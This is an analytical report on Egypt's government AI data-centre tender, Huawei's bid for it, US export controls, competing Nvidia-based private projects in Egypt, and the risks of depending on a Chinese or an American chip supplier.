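G42 and Core42 are exempt only until 6 April 2027. If they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply again. BIS doesn't explain what becoming a US company would involve. The condition is remarkable because a brother of the UAE's president controls G42.

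Until July, the UAE had the same two disadvantages under US export controls as Egypt. BIS evidently has discretion to remove them, but Egypt would find it difficult to match its reasons for doing so. BIS cited a formal defence partnership, Emirati help in the American campaign against Iran, a working system of export controls and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. It added in its announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its AI construction at home with investment in American data centres.

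The exemption for government agencies is the most relevant to the Egyptian tender. An Emirati ministry, or even the Emirati army, can now import Nvidia's chips without a licence. BIS is therefore willing to let a foreign state it trusts use American AI chips for military purposes. An Egyptian ministry would have to persuade BIS case by case.

### China's many smaller deals

The fullest count of Chinese technology deals in the region comes from the China Tracker, a database run by the Middle East Broadcasting Networks (MBN). The US Congress funds MBN through the US Agency for Global Media, and MBN describes itself as "America’s voice in the region". It also publishes Alhurra, which has covered Huawei's bid closely. The database draws on public sources in Chinese, English and Arabic, according to Mitchell's *China Tracker* (2025), so it can miss unannounced deals.

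The tracker shows dozens of agreements involving Chinese technology giants in Saudi Arabia and the UAE since 2018. Huawei agreed in 2020 to develop AI that reads Arabic script and understands Arabic speech. Baidu, the search company, signed research partnerships on cloud computing and self-driving cars in 2023. Lee finds that much of the activity concerns surveillance and smart cities, where governments use cameras, sensors and software to manage things like traffic and crime. Little of it involves the most powerful computing.

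The largest Chinese contract with a published value is a $206 million joint venture from 2022 with SenseTime, a Hong Kong facial-recognition company. Most of the Chinese contracts have no published value, so there may well be bigger ones. AGBI, a Gulf business publication, reported the $206 million as an investment by a company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, so it is the amount of Saudi money going into the venture, not the price of Chinese technology the kingdom bought. By comparison, 35,000 Nvidia chips would cost about $1.4 billion at an assumed $40,000 each.

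MBN's findings suit its sponsor because they make the Chinese presence look small and sinister. An MBN newsletter, *Great Power Competition and the MBN Advantage*, describes a worldwide pattern of Chinese financing "eroding national sovereignty". But the tracker's data editor, Paul Wang, found no clear winner in the region in *Digital Dead Heat in the Desert*, a less flattering conclusion for the United States. Wang quotes RAND economist Howard Shatz, who thinks both countries are doing well. Shatz says Chinese equipment is cost-effective, works at least well enough and comes with few political commitments.

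Wang also reports that Chinese surveillance exports to the region have grown steadily since 2022, with the UAE, Turkey and Saudi Arabia buying the most. Chinese companies thus already have success nearby selling products like the cameras and recognition software in Huawei's offer to Egypt, but the chips in the offer are unusual.

Chinese companies are also building more cloud capacity in the Gulf. Alibaba opened another data centre in Dubai in October 2025. ByteDance's cloud business is working with the Saudi phone company Mobily on its first data centre in the Middle East, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (2026). Tencent, which has invested $150 million in the kingdom, now has a licence to serve Saudi government and financial clients. American companies still spend much more, with Amazon alone spending $5.3 billion on data centres in Saudi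 Arabia.

Few of these reports say whose chips the Chinese companies use. Taibo's *SenseTime will establish an Artificial Intelligence Joint Innovation Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) does report that SenseTime's Saudi venture was building computing infrastructure with Chinese-made chips, but Taibo is a minor site and doesn't say who made the chips or how many there were. If the report is right, Chinese AI chips may have reached the region before Egypt's tender, though they were not necessarily Huawei's.

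### The stalled data centre in Kenya

In May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington, Microsoft and G42 promised to spend $1 billion on a data centre in Kenya, near the Olkaria geothermal fields about 100 kilometres north-west of Nairobi. Government offices and businesses would rent Microsoft's cloud services from it, starting in May 2026. The Biden administration had arranged the deal to counter Chinese influence in East Africa.

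By September 2025 the developers had not broken ground. The following spring Ruto blamed the power supply. According to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026), he said the centre would need a third of Kenya's 3,000 megawatts of generating capacity, and that to switch it on, "we would need to shut off power for half the country".

Scarce electricity is a good reason not to build the whole Olkaria project, but it doesn't explain why the first phase never started. Ruto was describing the project at its eventual size of 1 gigawatt. PC Gamer reports that the $1 billion was for the first phase, which would have been much smaller. Stargate UAE costs about $30 billion for 1 gigawatt. At that price, $1 billion would buy roughly 33 megawatts, about 1% of Kenya's generating capacity. It could buy more megawatts of an ordinary cloud centre, which has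 fewer expensive chips, but even 100 megawatts would have been only 3%. Another company, Nxtra, began building a 44-megawatt data centre in Kenya in September 2025.

Money explains the breakdown better than electricity does. Microsoft and G42 had asked the Kenyan government to pay for a set amount of capacity each year, and the talks failed when the government couldn't guarantee as much as Microsoft wanted, people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg (*Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands*, 2026). Kenyan officials separately told Semafor that the treasury had declined to approve the technology ministry's proposal. Ruto also had a political reason to talk about electricity, since he was using the data centre to argue for a $38 billion programme of energy and other infrastructure.

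Sources disagree about whether Microsoft and G42's data centre project in Kenya is dead. TechTrendsKE's *Kenya Slows Microsoft-G42 Data Centre Push Over Power Constraints* (2026) says Kenya suspended the plans, and Semafor thought them unlikely to go ahead. Tanui, a Kenyan official, insisted that they had "not failed or withdrawn" but said the scale still needed work. Bloomberg's sources likewise thought the companies might build something smaller. Kimani's *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns* (2026) still described the project as undecided on 23 May 2026. None of these accounts reports a formal cancellation, so the project was best described as stalled at that point.

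The Kenyan case shows that Microsoft may want a commitment to pay for computing before it builds in a poorer country. The Egyptian state could make that commitment fairly easily under its tender, because it intends to use the computing itself. Egypt's export plan is closer to the Kenyan project, since somebody would have to bear the risk that foreign customers don't buy the computing.

American suppliers have made more progress in South Africa, where Microsoft already has data centres and in April 2026 announced another $329 million for them. Cassava Technologies, an African company, chose South Africa as the first site for its Nvidia chips and plans to expand to other countries, including Egypt.

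### How Egypt differs from the Gulf

Saudi Arabia and the UAE's decision to forgo Huawei's chips is weak evidence of what Egypt will do. They wanted hundreds of thousands of chips, far more than Huawei was offering abroad in 2025, so they gave up almost nothing. Egypt's government wants a system small enough for Huawei to supply in full, so promising not to use Huawei's chips, as Humain did, would mean turning down a real offer.

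Egypt also has less to offer in return. The UAE could promise large investments in American data centres, but Egypt is heavily in debt and has no comparable fund. It can't offer much electricity either, though that matters mainly for its export plan. According to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, the Abu Dhabi campus at full size could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, and its planners regard cheap energy as a selling point.

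The Gulf deals had Trump's personal attention, whereas only the State Department is known to have taken up Egypt's much smaller tender.

The Gulf projects also differ in purpose from Egypt's. OpenAI, xAI and other American companies will use much of the computing in the Gulf, and they have their own reasons to watch who else uses the machines. An Egyptian government system would have no American tenants, so US officials would have to rely on inspections and whatever the ministries chose to report.

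American officials could also put pressure on Egypt through military aid, which is worth $1.3 billion a year. The commentator Neil Thompson suggests that the United States could threaten to withdraw such aid from governments that come to depend on Chinese AI. One year's aid to Egypt is about 20 times the likely price of Huawei's 2,008 chips, so the threat would be powerful but out of proportion. Thompson doesn't report that anyone has made it.

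## What has Egypt done since the bid became public?

As of early December 2026, the Egyptian government had not publicly awarded the tender to Huawei or anyone else. Since the bid became public, Egypt has signed about 25 agreements with China, and private companies have announced two data centres in Egypt with a combined price of $1.75 billion. Both are separate from the project Huawei bid for, and the larger one will use Nvidia technology.

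### Xi's visit

Xi Jinping visited Cairo on 1 and 2 September. Egypt and China signed 25 agreements, according to *The Two Key Takeaways From Xi’s Egypt Visit* (Hamzawy, 2026). *Egypt and China take united stance on Nile water, Palestine and Taiwan* (Tabikha, 2026) reports five formal deals and more than 20 other documents. One of the five deals was on information technology. The others covered economic cooperation, industry and supply chains, the Suez Canal Economic Zone, and the links between Egypt's development plan and China's programme for building infrastructure abroad, the Belt and Road Initiative.

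News organisations differ on whether Egypt and China signed anything about AI. China Daily's *Xi leaves Egypt after state visit* (2026) lists AI among the subjects of documents signed in front of the two presidents. *Egypt moves to build $1 bn AI data centre with Nvidia tech* (2026), an AFP story in The Peninsula, reports that the two countries agreed to expand cooperation on AI but signed no concrete agreements. Both accounts could be right, because governments often sign promises to cooperate that don't oblige anyone to buy or build anything.

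In the Egyptian Presidency's *Egypt-China Joint Communiqué on the Further Deepening of their Comprehensive Strategic Partnership* (2026), the two presidents encourage companies from both countries to take on joint projects in AI and other fields, and agree to expand collaboration in cloud computing, data centres, semiconductors and cybersecurity. The text doesn't mention Huawei, its chips or the tender. This is weak evidence about Huawei's chances, since it would have been odd for two presidents to name one bidder while a tender was open. A paragraph on policing covers organised crime, extradition and counter-terrorism, but not surveillance technology.

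The financial paragraphs may be more useful to Huawei. The presidents welcomed the renewal and enlargement of their countries' currency swap and agreed to promote trade and investment in their own currencies. Both measures would help Egypt pay in yuan, although the presidents didn't connect them to any purchase.

In the same statement, the Chinese government praised Egypt's principle of "strategic balance", which means working with both China and its rivals. Hamzawy, who directs the Middle East programme at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, argues that Egypt is adding partners and does not want to tie itself to a single superpower. The trade figures fit this view. Egypt's annual trade with China is about $20 billion, and its trade with the United States was $15.7 billion in 2025, according to Samy Magdy (2026) of the Associated Press in *China builds ‘soft power’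 with Egypt as Jinping cultivates relationships*.

### The meeting with Heka Data

On 3 September, the day after Xi left, Communications Minister Raafat Hendy met Heka Data and a group of American data-centre developers. They discussed a hub for AI and "hyperscale" data centres, the very large kind that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft use, according to Business Today Egypt's *Egypt explores major data center, AI hub with US consortium* (2026).

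The reports describe the same meeting, but their details differ enough that they could be mistaken for accounts of several. Some spell the minister's name "Hindi". Amwal Al Ghad's *Egypt eyes hyperscale data centre, AI zone* calls the company HEKA Insights, and it is almost certainly also the Heca Data that signed a power supply agreement in June. ITWeb Africa's *Egypt explores hyperscale data centre hub* describes Heka Data as American, while the other reports treat it as separate from the American group.

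The Egyptian communications ministry called the visitors a "US consortium", which sounds like the group the State Department was trying to assemble against Huawei, but no public evidence connects the two. AFP noted that the consortium's members were unnamed, so outsiders can't check whether any of them had spoken to the State Department.

The circumstances suggest a separate project. Heka Data signed its power agreement two months before Bloomberg reported Huawei's bid. The State Department is known to have contacted two chip designers and Microsoft, whereas the minister's visitors develop data centres. Their hub would use Egypt's submarine cables and fibre network to serve the wider region, while Huawei offered machines for the Egyptian state.

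Egypt sent senior officials from the telecoms regulator, the agency that promotes the IT industry, and Telecom Egypt to a meeting with Heka Data and a US consortium, according to Telecompaper's *Egypt meets Heka Data and US consortium over integrated data centre*. That suggests serious interest, but the project was at an early stage. The two sides reviewed its preliminary size and possible phases, and the companies still had to complete studies and official procedures.

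### The Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy project

Five days later, Vodafone Business, Cassava Technologies and Elsewedy Electric signed a more definite deal at the Grand Egyptian Museum, which Xi had just toured. They agreed to set up Africa Data Centers Egypt, as Tanner reports in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy Electric form Africa Data Centers Egypt*. The same day, Vodafone and Cassava signed a separate agreement for an "AI factory" (Nvidia's favoured term for a data centre full of AI chips) within the project.

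Williams (2026), in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*, describes how the three companies will divide the work. Vodafone will sell cloud services and bring in business customers. Cassava will run the data centres and handle the relationship with Nvidia. Elsewedy, an Egyptian maker of cables and electrical equipment, will build the site and its power connections.

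Customers will rent time on the Nvidia chips instead of buying their own. In *Launch of Egypt’s First National AI Factory Through Vodafone Business Partnership*, Cassava Technologies lists government bodies among the expected users and promises that data will stay in Egypt. A ministry could therefore get some of what the state's tender was meant to provide without owning any machines.

#### The chips and the missing licence

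Cassava's announcement doesn't give the model or number of chips. The best clue is an older plan by Nvidia and Cassava to put 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and another 12,000 in Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco over three to four years, as reported in Intelligent CIO Africa's *NVIDIA and Cassava Technologies launch US$700m AI data centre rollout across Africa*. An even split among those four countries would give Egypt 3,000.

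Those chips would have about three times the peak speed of the 2,008 chips Huawei offered if they were only as fast as Nvidia's older H100, and almost eight times if they were B300s. The private centre could therefore be much more powerful than the government's, even if Cassava delivered only a modest part of its African plan.

Neither Cassava nor the Egyptian ministry has announced an American export licence for the chips. Cassava will need one. The company has its headquarters in the United Kingdom, according to the World Economic Forum's *Cassava Technologies*, so the US Bureau of Industry and Security's presumption of approval should apply.

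Cassava already has Nvidia chips in South Africa, but the 2023 licence rule didn't cover that country, so this doesn't show how quickly BIS would act on Egypt. American officials could also use the application as leverage over the government tender.

#### What $1 billion would pay for

The project is to start with 20 megawatts of capacity in its first three years and eventually reach 200. According to tech.africa's *Egypt's first AI data centre targets 20 MW and $1bn*, the partners expect the first phase to attract about $200 million of foreign investment and total investment to reach $1 billion at full capacity. Many headlines gave only the full-capacity figures.

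Those sums are too small for a centre full of AI chips. Stargate UAE, OpenAI's cluster in Abu Dhabi, costs about $30 million a megawatt.

| Stage | Announced investment | Investment per megawatt | Cost at Stargate UAE's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, 20 MW | $200 million | $10 million | $600 million |
| Full size, 200 MW | $1 billion | $5 million | $6 billion |

At that rate, $1 billion would cover the first phase and a little more, but only a sixth of the full project.

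The price of the chips alone leads to a similar conclusion. If each accelerator draws 2 kilowatts and costs $40,000, a 20-megawatt centre would hold 10,000 of them, worth $400 million, which is twice the announced investment for that phase. Filling 200 megawatts would take $4 billion of chips, excluding the cost of buildings.

So the partners probably don't intend to fill the site with Nvidia chips at their own expense. They may be counting mainly the buildings and electrical equipment and expecting customers to install their own computers. Much of the space could also go to ordinary servers, which cost far less per megawatt. Tanner describes the AI centre as one part of the data-centre project, although AFP and other outlets treated the whole 200 megawatts as an AI facility.

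At Stargate UAE's cost per megawatt, the $200 million would buy about 7 megawatts of AI computing, enough for some 3,300 chips. That is close to an even share of the 15,000 chips Cassava plans for Africa, which would be about 3,000. Cassava has budgeted $700 million for the 15,000, or about $47,000 each, so 3,000 would cost $140 million and fit within the first phase.

The $200 million may also exclude Egyptian money, since the ministry counted only foreign direct investment. Vodafone Egypt says the AI factory is part of its plan to invest more than 20 billion Egyptian pounds (about $400 million) this financial year. But that budget also has to cover its phone network and the rest of its business, so only some of it can go towards AI.

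The later stages look least certain. To expand from 20 to 200 megawatts, the venture would have to add 180 megawatts for $800 million, or $4.4 million a megawatt, which is less than half the rate for the first phase. A larger site spreads some costs, but probably not enough to explain the difference. TelcoTitans' *Vodafone signs pair of data centre deals in $1bn AI bet* calls the venture a "potential" $1 billion one, which describes it better than most headlines did.

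#### Progress by November

Two months after the signing, the companies had reported no construction milestones or customer contracts, according to Williams. That is not alarming for a project with a three-year first phase, but Cassava has been late before in South Africa, where it promised Nvidia computing by June 2025 and began installing it only in March 2026.

TechMoran's *Cassava Technologies Deploys NVIDIA-powered AI Factory in South Africa* reports the South African centre's launch, which makes Cassava a more credible partner than a developer with only a memorandum. Egypt's full project would still be much larger. Williams cites an industry estimate of 360 megawatts of active data-centre capacity across Africa, so a 200-megawatt site would equal more than half of that.

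### A memorandum with Nvidia, and another data centre

By 24 September the communications ministry was preparing a memorandum of understanding directly with Nvidia. It would cover AI, computing, digital skills and start-ups (Whitehead, 2026, *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups*). No signing had been reported by early December.

Nvidia is one of the companies the State Department contacted about Egypt, so this memorandum is the closest thing on the public record to a result of that effort, though the connection is a guess. Nvidia has its own reasons to seek good relations with the Egyptian government, since Egypt is about to get Nvidia chips through Cassava, and companies often do this through memorandums that include training and start-ups. Such documents seldom commit a company to supply anything.

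In November the American technology company Aedan Looking Glass and the developer Magnom Properties announced a $750 million AI data centre in the New Administrative Capital. XOL Africa's headline calls both companies "US firms", but Magnom has Saudi backing.

At Stargate UAE's cost per megawatt, $750 million would pay for about 25 megawatts of AI computing. That is several times the power Huawei's chips would need, so this project, if built, would be much bigger than the one in the tender. Unlike the Vodafone project, one of its developers is an American company. But it is a property venture between two private firms, with no known connection to the State Department or the Egyptian government's tender.

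The projects are easy to confuse because most of them involve AI, data centres and Americans.

| Project | Who is behind it | Price | Public status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tender | Egyptian state; Huawei is the only known bidder | Not public | No award announced by early December |
| Heka Data hub | Heka Data and unnamed US developers | Not public | Under discussion in September |
| Africa Data Centers Egypt | Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy | $200 million, rising to $1 billion | Agreements signed; no construction reported by 7 November |
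| New Administrative Capital centre | Aedan Looking Glass and Magnom | $750 million | Partnership announced in November |

### Where the tender stands

Very little about the tender has become public since August. Al-Eqtisadiah's report that month named no winner. On 9 September Nieuws.nl's *Egypte zet stap naar eerste AI-datacenter met Nvidia* (2026), a story credited to the Dutch news agency ANP and Bloomberg, mentioned Huawei's bid alongside the Nvidia project but didn't report that the new project had replaced the tender or that Huawei had lost. No later Egyptian, Arabic-language or Bloomberg report of an award, a cancellation or a new deadline had been found by early December.

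The simplest explanation is that officials haven't decided. The bid had been public for little more than three months, a short time for a government to buy an unfamiliar and politically awkward system. Governments often keep military and police contracts secret, so officials could also have picked a supplier in private, or they could have quietly dropped the plan.

Egypt had some reasons to wait. After the 950DT's release, officials could see how it performed for Chinese customers. Waiting would also improve Egypt's chances of a second offer, now that American companies can apply for government help with a single foreign deal.

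Waiting could also cost money, because Huawei has already raised the 950DT's price and a bidder normally holds its quote for only a limited time. If Huawei needs 12 months from signing, a contract signed in December 2026 would give Egypt its data centres at the end of 2027.

The Vodafone project may weaken the case for part of Huawei's offer. Civilian ministries that only want to run an Arabic assistant could rent Nvidia chips from Vodafone, and could pay in Egyptian pounds if Vodafone priced the service that way. The armed forces and police would have more reason to want their own machines, because they would be reluctant to put targeting data or the population register on a system shared with private companies. The government might therefore buy a smaller system, mainly for security work.

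### Did the deal go to Washington?

Lee's Alhurra article, "Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington", moves from Huawei's bid to the American response, the Heka Data meeting and then the Nvidia project. A reader could easily conclude that the United States had won the contract Huawei bid for.

The September project is a commercial data centre planned by Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy, and is separate from the state data centres Huawei bid to build. Egypt could therefore accept Huawei's offer without cancelling anything the three companies signed.

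None of the three companies is American, either. Vodafone is British, Elsewedy is Egyptian, and Cassava has African roots but is run from the United Kingdom. The project is private, but the Egyptian state has an indirect interest in it through state-controlled Telecom Egypt, which owns about 45% of Vodafone Egypt.

The timing also counts against Lee's version. Cassava had named Egypt as one of the next countries for its Nvidia computing by 23 September 2025, according to FinTech Gate's *Cassava Technologies and «Accenture» Accelerate Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Cloud Adoption Across Africa* (2025). That was 11 months before Bloomberg reported Huawei's bid, so the State Department's response can't have started the plan. American diplomats might have encouraged the companies to sign sooner, or the Egyptian government might have welcomed an American-linked announcement a week after Xi's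 visit, but nobody has produced evidence of either.

Lee's argument about the technology is stronger. The first large AI centre that Egypt has announced will use American chips, and the US government will decide whether they can be shipped. Nvidia would also gain a foothold in Egypt.

The American share of the money may be modest, though. If Egypt received 3,000 chips at $40,000 each, Nvidia and its distributors would take in about $120 million, or 12% of the reported $1 billion. The companies would have to fill much more of the site with Nvidia hardware for this to be a significant sale for Nvidia, and their announced investment wouldn't cover that.

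## How much does it matter who supplies the chips?

The supplier matters, but the contract may matter more, because it will settle who runs the data centres, who holds the encryption keys and who owns the software. Commentators tend to see more at stake. Al Jazeera's analysis of 4 September presented the tender as a strategic decision for Egypt, and Adeli, who cites it, writes that the contest will determine "which technological ecosystem Egypt will inhabit".

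That view combines several claims, any of which could be right without the others. One is that a small sale would lead to larger ones, and another is that Egypt would find it hard to leave its supplier. People also worry that a foreign government could read Egypt's data or shut down its machines. Some think Egypt benefits from having two countries compete.

### Would one sale lead to many?

Huawei built its telecoms business partly on small orders in countries its rivals had neglected, and it now operates in over 170 countries, according to *Countering the Digital Silk Road* (Chilukuri and Scanlon, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Other phone companies could inspect the working networks before placing their own orders, and the revenue helped pay for better equipment.

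An Egyptian government data centre might do the same for Ascend chips. According to MEA Tech Watch, it could give Huawei a significant reference customer in the Middle East and Africa. The commentator Thompson (2026) sees a small project as China's opening to challenge the American lead. Huawei clearly hopes for repeat business, since the reference design it released in April is for data centres across North Africa (iAfrica).

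The comparison with telecoms is weaker than it looks, because phone companies keep their equipment for many years and add to it. When they moved to 5G, most began by attaching new radios to their existing 4G networks, which was easiest with equipment from the same maker. The choice of 4G supplier therefore often strongly influenced the choice of 5G supplier.

AI chips age much faster. Nvidia's best chip went from about 1 PFLOPS in the BF16 format in 2022 to 4 in 2026. If that pace continued, a 2030 chip would reach 16, and 61 of them would match the BF16 speed of all 2,008 chips in Huawei's offer. Nvidia already puts more chips than that in a single rack. Egypt would soon have to choose hardware again, and its old Huawei machines would be a poor reason to stay with Huawei. Huawei would still have some advantage from the software and trained staff already in place, and it plans new Ascend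 generations for 2027 and 2028.

Scarcity would limit Huawei's large sales more than its small ones, so it could supply several small government systems well before it could compete for the Gulf's biggest projects. theCUBE Research, the consultancy, names Nigeria, Pakistan, Indonesia, Vietnam and Morocco as considering similar deals, though it gives no evidence. If those five countries and Egypt each bought 2,008 chips, the total would be about 12,000, less than 4% of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. An order for 300,000 chips, the number the US agreed to authorise for Qatar, would take nearly all of that output.

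Huawei would also face stronger competition than it did in telecoms. Chilukuri and Scanlon argue that Western companies couldn't match the state-subsidised 4G and 5G offers from Huawei and ZTE, but that American firms now lead in AI and hold 70% of the global cloud market. They still don't trust the market to decide the outcome, and want the US government to help its companies sell abroad. David Sacks warned in 2025 that the American lead might not last, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025).

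An Egyptian sale might also be a poor advertisement for Huawei's chips. Huawei could hardly show visitors around a data centre that served the army and police, and other governments would probably hear about it if the chips performed badly. Brazil may be a better showcase, because a research network will run its Huawei system and other governments may be able to study it whatever Egypt decides.

### What would tie Egypt to its supplier?

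Adeli argues that buying chips can lead to dependence because the company selling them may also supply the software, cloud design, security, maintenance and next generation of hardware. Each purchase makes the next one from the same company more convenient. Leaving that company then becomes expensive, as Mohamed Azzam told Alhurra.

The difficulty of switching suppliers would depend on what Egypt wanted to move. Karnak, the national language model, should be fairly easy to move. A model with 70 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers takes up 140 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit connection can copy in about 19 minutes, though engineers would still have to adapt the software around it. The 950 series also supports Huawei's own number format, HiF8, so it would be sensible to keep a master copy of the model in a standard format. Training documents are just as easy to move, provided the contract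 gives Egypt the right to export them.

Applications are harder to move. A program written in an ordinary framework such as PyTorch may need few changes, while one that relies on Huawei's CANN may need a lot of rewriting. iFlytek would presumably still own its recognition models, so Egypt could lose access to them when the contract ended.

In face recognition, for example, one company's templates don't work with another company's model, so a new supplier would have to create them again from the original identity-card photographs. If Egypt has kept those photographs in a usable form, this would take little computing. At an assumed 1,000 photographs a second, a single accelerator could process 100 million in about 28 hours.

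The connections around the templates would take far longer to replace. theCUBE Research warns that a state can switch business software but not its civil registry. But Egypt already has a registry, and the reported offer is to check people and vehicles against it. If iFlytek's software only reads the records, officials can disconnect it. The supplier would be much harder to replace if officials let it rebuild the registry in its own format and then linked hospitals, passport offices and police stations to it, because engineers would have to replace and test every link.

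Egypt is also short of people who could do this work, and Huawei's courses there have mostly taught students to maintain Huawei equipment. Azzam warned that without a real transfer of knowledge, the project could increase Egypt's dependence instead of building its own abilities.

American suppliers also create this kind of dependence. CUDA ties programmers to Nvidia, and a ministry that built its services on Microsoft's cloud would depend on Microsoft's databases and security tools as well as the chips underneath. Leaving an American supplier can be hard. DeepSeek tried to train on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed, and returned to Nvidia.

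On purely technical grounds, Egypt could probably switch from Huawei's chips to Nvidia's more easily than the other way round, because developers usually make AI software work on Nvidia's chips first. theCUBE Research calls buying Huawei's Ascend chips a "one-way commitment" because of the US warning about using them. The rule behind that warning, General Prohibition 10, might make the chips hard to resell, but it wouldn't prevent Egypt from switching them off and buying others.

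Dependence is therefore a good reason to be careful about applications and identity systems, but a weaker reason to reject either maker's chips. Egypt could check that it could still switch suppliers by regularly running Karnak on a few chips rented from another company. If that took a week to arrange one year and three months the next, officials would know that Egypt was becoming more dependent.

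### Who could read the data?

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is the usual reason for distrusting a Chinese supplier. It requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. The law also requires intelligence agencies to respect people's lawful rights, but it sets out no procedure for a company to ask a court to block a request.

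Huawei has said it would refuse to spy on its customers. In 2018 the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun argued on Huawei's behalf that Chinese law doesn't let officials order companies to plant back doors and doesn't apply to Huawei's foreign subsidiaries. Donald Clarke, an American professor of Chinese law, replied that the wording of statutes matters little if a company has no practical way to refuse the Chinese government. Even if Zhong Lun was right about subsidiaries, Chinese engineers working in Cairo would still have duties under Chinese law as citizens.

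Critics usually reply by citing the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" in response to a valid legal demand, even if the data is stored abroad. Investigators generally need a judge's warrant for the contents of messages and files. A company can challenge a demand, but the Act's special procedure for conflicts with foreign law covers only countries that have an agreement with the United States, and Egypt has none.

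The CLOUD Act would matter if Egypt rented computing from Microsoft, but much less if it bought Nvidia chips and ran them itself, because Nvidia wouldn't hold the data. The Act is also mainly a tool for criminal investigations. A foreign army or police force would worry more about American intelligence law. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, has let US agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American providers without a separate warrant for each target.

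On paper, the American system has more outside checks, since judges approve warrants under one law and yearly surveillance rules under the other. Those checks matter to a company that wants to resist an order. They are less reassuring to the Egyptian government, which would be a natural target for American intelligence and would probably never learn of a secret order.

The Chinese government rejects the suggestion that its companies are the greater danger. In Xinhua's *China refutes U.S. allegations aimed at Chinese tech firms* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said Chinese technology companies strictly follow local laws abroad, and accused the United States of long-running tapping, surveillance and cyber-attacks in Latin America. He was answering a question about that region, two days before Huawei's Egyptian bid became public. The accusation has some basis. Documents that Edward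 Snowden took from the US National Security Agency show that the agency intercepted American network equipment on its way to foreign customers and installed surveillance tools in it.

No public evidence shows that either government has used an AI data centre to spy on a customer, but a buyer can't wait for it, because successful spying leaves little trace. Egypt can more usefully ask how much access the supplier would need, which depends heavily on who runs the machines.

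| Arrangement | What the supplier could see | How the supplier could disrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt owns and runs the machines, with no outside connection | What its engineers see on supervised visits | Withhold parts and updates |
| Egypt owns the machines, but the supplier's staff run them | Most data while the machines are processing it | Withdraw staff or change the software |
| Egypt rents computing from a cloud company | Data during processing, and stored data if the company holds the keys | Close the account |

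Encryption scrambles stored data so that nobody can read it without a key. An Egyptian agency could keep the keys in a hardware security module, a device designed to use a key without revealing it. Huawei or Microsoft then could not read a stolen disk or a backup copy. The CLOUD Act gives American investigators no new power to make a company decrypt data it has no key for.

Local keys would not solve the whole problem, because ordinary processors have to decrypt data before they can work on it. An engineer with full control of the machine could copy the data at that point. Some newer chips, including Nvidia's, can keep data encrypted outside the processor, but the customer then has to trust the chip's designer.

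Having Egyptians operate the system would make more difference than holding the keys locally. They could approve each visit by the supplier's engineers, record what the engineers did, and test updates on a separate machine before installing them. They could also keep the system off the internet to prevent it from sending data out at night, as computers at the African Union's headquarters allegedly did. Security fixes would arrive more slowly, and an engineer might have to fly in to repair a fault. These drawbacks would be tolerable for a police or military system but a nuisance for a public assistant, which needs a connection anyway.

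This protection depends on Egypt having enough capable people. An operator who can't understand an update will probably install whatever the supplier sends. Local control also wouldn't protect Egyptians from their own government, which could use the machines as it liked.

### Who could stop the machines?

American officials can apply pressure through export licences, which BIS can suspend or revoke without notice. theCUBE Research argues that American restrictions are at least open to negotiation and legal challenge. Negotiation is plausible, but a legal challenge would be difficult because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review in the 2018 statute that governs them.

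Revoking a licence would block chips that hadn't yet left for Egypt and could delay replacements. It wouldn't switch off chips already running there, and Nvidia says its chips have no remote kill switch. The Chinese government could similarly tell Huawei to stop sending parts. Either way, Egypt could carry on for some time with a store of spares, gradually losing capacity as chips failed.

A cloud company can act much faster. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Rights groups might welcome a company being able to cut off an Egyptian surveillance system in this way. Egypt's security agencies would probably prefer to own their machines, whoever made them, to avoid that risk.

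Chilukuri and Scanlon favour American technology, but they warn that the US government can't ask developing countries to limit China's leverage over them while it exploits its own through rapidly changing tariffs and export controls. Egyptian officials could reasonably regard both suppliers as politically risky and focus on being able to withstand an interruption.

### Would a rival offer get Egypt better terms?

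With two serious offers, Egypt could ask each supplier to improve on the other's price, training or security terms. MEA Tech Watch and Channel Insider both expected an American bid to strengthen Egypt's position. Huawei might accept a low profit to win its first known foreign customer, and the US government might offer cheap finance to stop it. The order is small, so neither concession would cost much.

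Egypt's foreign policy seems well suited to this. Hamzawy writes that Egypt now refuses to bind itself to one superpower, whereas in the 1950s and 1960s it was the Soviet Union's main ally in the Middle East. A June report from Harvard's Belfer Center (2026) calls the policy "strategic partnership without strategic alignment" and adds that Egypt still prioritises its relationship with the United States.

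Egyptian officials sound equally open to both sides. At the September meeting with American developers, Communications Minister Raafat Hendy said Egypt welcomed international partnerships that would help bring in the latest technology, the Egyptian newspaper Youm7 (2026) reported.

Some observers think China has the better offer for a government that dislikes conditions. Asia Global Institute's *Why Egypt is welcoming China with open arms instead of the US* (2025) summarises an article in which two of its former fellows, Sebastian Contin Trillo-Figueroa and Mohamed Ibrahim Hafez, argue that China provides money and engineering while respecting Egypt's autonomy. Azzam told Alhurra that American chip restrictions could push developing countries towards systems they can get, even if those perform less well.

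Competition helps Egypt only if each supplier believes it might lose. Huawei may have concluded from the news that no American bid is coming. The publicity still helped Egypt a little, because Huawei can't be sure.

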